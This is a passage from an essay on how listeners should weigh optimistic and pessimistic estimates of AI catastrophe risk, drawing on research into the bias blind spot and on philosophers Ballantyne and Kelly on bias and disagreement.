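A listener who knows about both temperaments may still have good reason to discount one estimate more than the other. Suppose research showed that people as cheerful as Ben give a low estimate with a probability of 0.45 when H is true, instead of 0.6, and still with a probability of 0.9 when H is false. His ratio would then be 0.5. Combined with Ana's ratio of 1.5, this would bring the listener's probability for H to about 16 per cent. The listener would be justified in ending up closer to Ben's view because his temperament distorts his estimate less than Ana's distorts hers.

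The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) says in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that for such a discount you need reason to believe that some factor tends to bias judgements on the question and that it applies to this person's judgement. You must also know of nothing that counteracts it. He borrows the example of a school music contest where you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight. But if he is also a professional judge of such contests, with training that helps him avoid favouritism, you can no longer assume that being Aksel's father has biased him.

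A career spent building AI might affect a researcher's judgement the way fatherhood affects the judgement of the man at the contest. But a researcher who regularly asks critics to look for flaws in her forecasts may be more like the father who is a trained judge. The same applies to Ana if she has learned to correct for her anxiety.

Nobody has shown that temperament distorts pessimists' p(doom) more than optimists', or the reverse. A pessimist could cite the research on rosy expectations and Moore and Fresco's finding that depressed and non-depressed people alike were too positive on average, while an optimist could cite Hanson's argument that people's fears outgrow their hopes when they think about the whole world over fifty years. But much of the research on rosy expectations concerns people's own lives, and Hanson describes a mechanism without measuring it, so neither gives a listener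 good reason to discount only Ana or only Ben.

### Why people examine only the other side

One reason people do it anyway is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students' ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but remained, at 5.05 against 5.85. These students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to be less afraid of public speaking, possibly because people notice when they are putting something off but seldom notice when they are biased.

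In another of their experiments, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. The researchers then explained that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said their ratings had been too generous, while 63 per cent stood by them and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

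A third experiment comes closest to the dispute between Ana and Ben because it involved pairs of people who disagreed. Twenty pairs of strangers took what they thought was a test of social intelligence. The researchers told one person in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the person with the good score considered the test more valid than their partner did. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in these pairs rated how much the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test at 4.30 on average, and their own at 3.57.

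Most of that gap came from the participants who thought they had done well. They rated the influence at 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves, while those who thought they had done badly gave 3.60 and 3.40. People are evidently more suspicious of someone who fails a test and criticizes it than of someone who passes and praises it. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but something similar might happen with AI. Ana's fear is easy to see and seems to need explaining, but Ben's calm may not look like a feeling.

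The basic result has held up in larger studies. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, report three preregistered experiments with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by a standard deviation. Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed to have fewer shortcomings such as procrastination, but this gap was only about a third as large. The article also cites research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies influenced their colleagues but not themselves. *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a later review, reports that the blind spot begins in childhood and appears across cultures.

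People who say that they are less biased than others may sometimes be right. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility among others. But *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) reports that people also judge how biased someone is partly by whether they like that person. Participants considered themselves much less biased than someone they knew and disliked, but no less biased than someone they knew and liked. Democrats and Republicans thought themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. A listener who likes Ben and finds Ana tiresome will therefore probably suspect that anxiety biases her long before suspecting that cheerfulness biases him.

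### Kelly on disagreement and bias

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a reason for one-sided suspicion that doesn't depend on vanity or dislike. According to a review in Public Discourse (2023), his book *Bias* defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Whether someone looks biased to you therefore depends on what you think is correct. If you are sure that the evidence supports a p(doom) of 1 per cent and Ana is sure that it supports 30, she and her friends will all seem to you to overestimate the risk, while you and Ben will seem to her to underestimate it. The review says that two equally informed and rational people with the same evidence and opposite political views are each bound to think the other biased.

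"Bound to" is a little strong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a more critical review of the book, describes a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and wrongly penalises both teams equally often. His mistake is systematic, but we would call him incompetent, not biased. Similarly, Ben could think Ana misunderstands how AI works without thinking fear has distorted her judgement.

The impression that your opponents are biased doesn't justify dismissing them, even if it comes naturally. Ballantyne describes "dogmatic dismissal," in which you reason that you are right, so your opponent is wrong, and that bias must be the cause because your opponent isn't ignorant, stupid or careless. This reasoning would let you dismiss anyone who disagreed with you, including people who know far more than you do. If Ben infers that Ana is biased from his belief that the danger is small, he can't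 then count her bias as a reason to keep that belief.

Kelly's point also applies to Bengio's essay. In 2023 Bengio thought his earlier self had been wrong about AI, so he was judging someone he disagreed with. He would probably have found signs of bias in his old view even if feelings had played little part in it. Someone who had stopped fearing AI might likewise conclude that the fear had been irrational. People who change their minds can remember feelings that outsiders can only guess at, but they have a reason to look for those feelings mainly behind the view they gave up.

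According to the Notre Dame review, Kelly thinks that someone who really is unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to resist doubt, so two people who accuse each other of bias need not both become less confident. The reviewer objects with the example of Truenorth, who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun round, he points north correctly ten times, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks Truenorth is no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than someone making a lucky guess would be. Similarly, if Ana's judgement of AI is sound, her estimate is more likely to be right than Ben's, but that doesn't help her show that her judgement is the sound one.

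Neither Ana nor Ben can settle the matter by introspection. Kelly, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether we are biased. Ben may find no wishful thinking in himself and still be a wishful thinker. He would learn more by keeping a record of his estimates, and so would Ana.

### Symmetry and the starting point

An optimist might accept that the two sides' psychology cancels out and claim that this favours his own view. If we set aside Ana's fear and Ben's cheerfulness, he might say, we should return to the ordinary assumption that civilisation will carry on.

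But when the reports cancel out, each listener returns to their own starting point. The 20 per cent in the example was invented, and a listener who began 5 or 60 per cent confident in H would return to that figure instead. Optimists and pessimists also disagree about where to start. Ben might begin with humanity's record of surviving every technology it has invented. Ana might reply that none of those technologies could outthink people, so the record is weak evidence about one that could. They disagree about which past cases resemble advanced AI, and discounting both their estimates doesn't tell a listener who is right.

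Treating a low estimate as the default also assumes that the future will resemble the present, which is one of the habits that pessimists think leads optimists astray. Optimists may have good reasons for this assumption, but they need to give them. Pessimists who assume that a more intelligent being will always displace a less intelligent one need to give their reasons too.

People sometimes defend their starting point as the cautious one. Bengio, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, observes that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. In 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leó Szilárd were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent. Szilárd recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilárd thought it was to assume that it would happen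 and take every precaution. Precautions can make sense at 10 per cent, so neither kind of caution was a reason to raise or lower the estimate.
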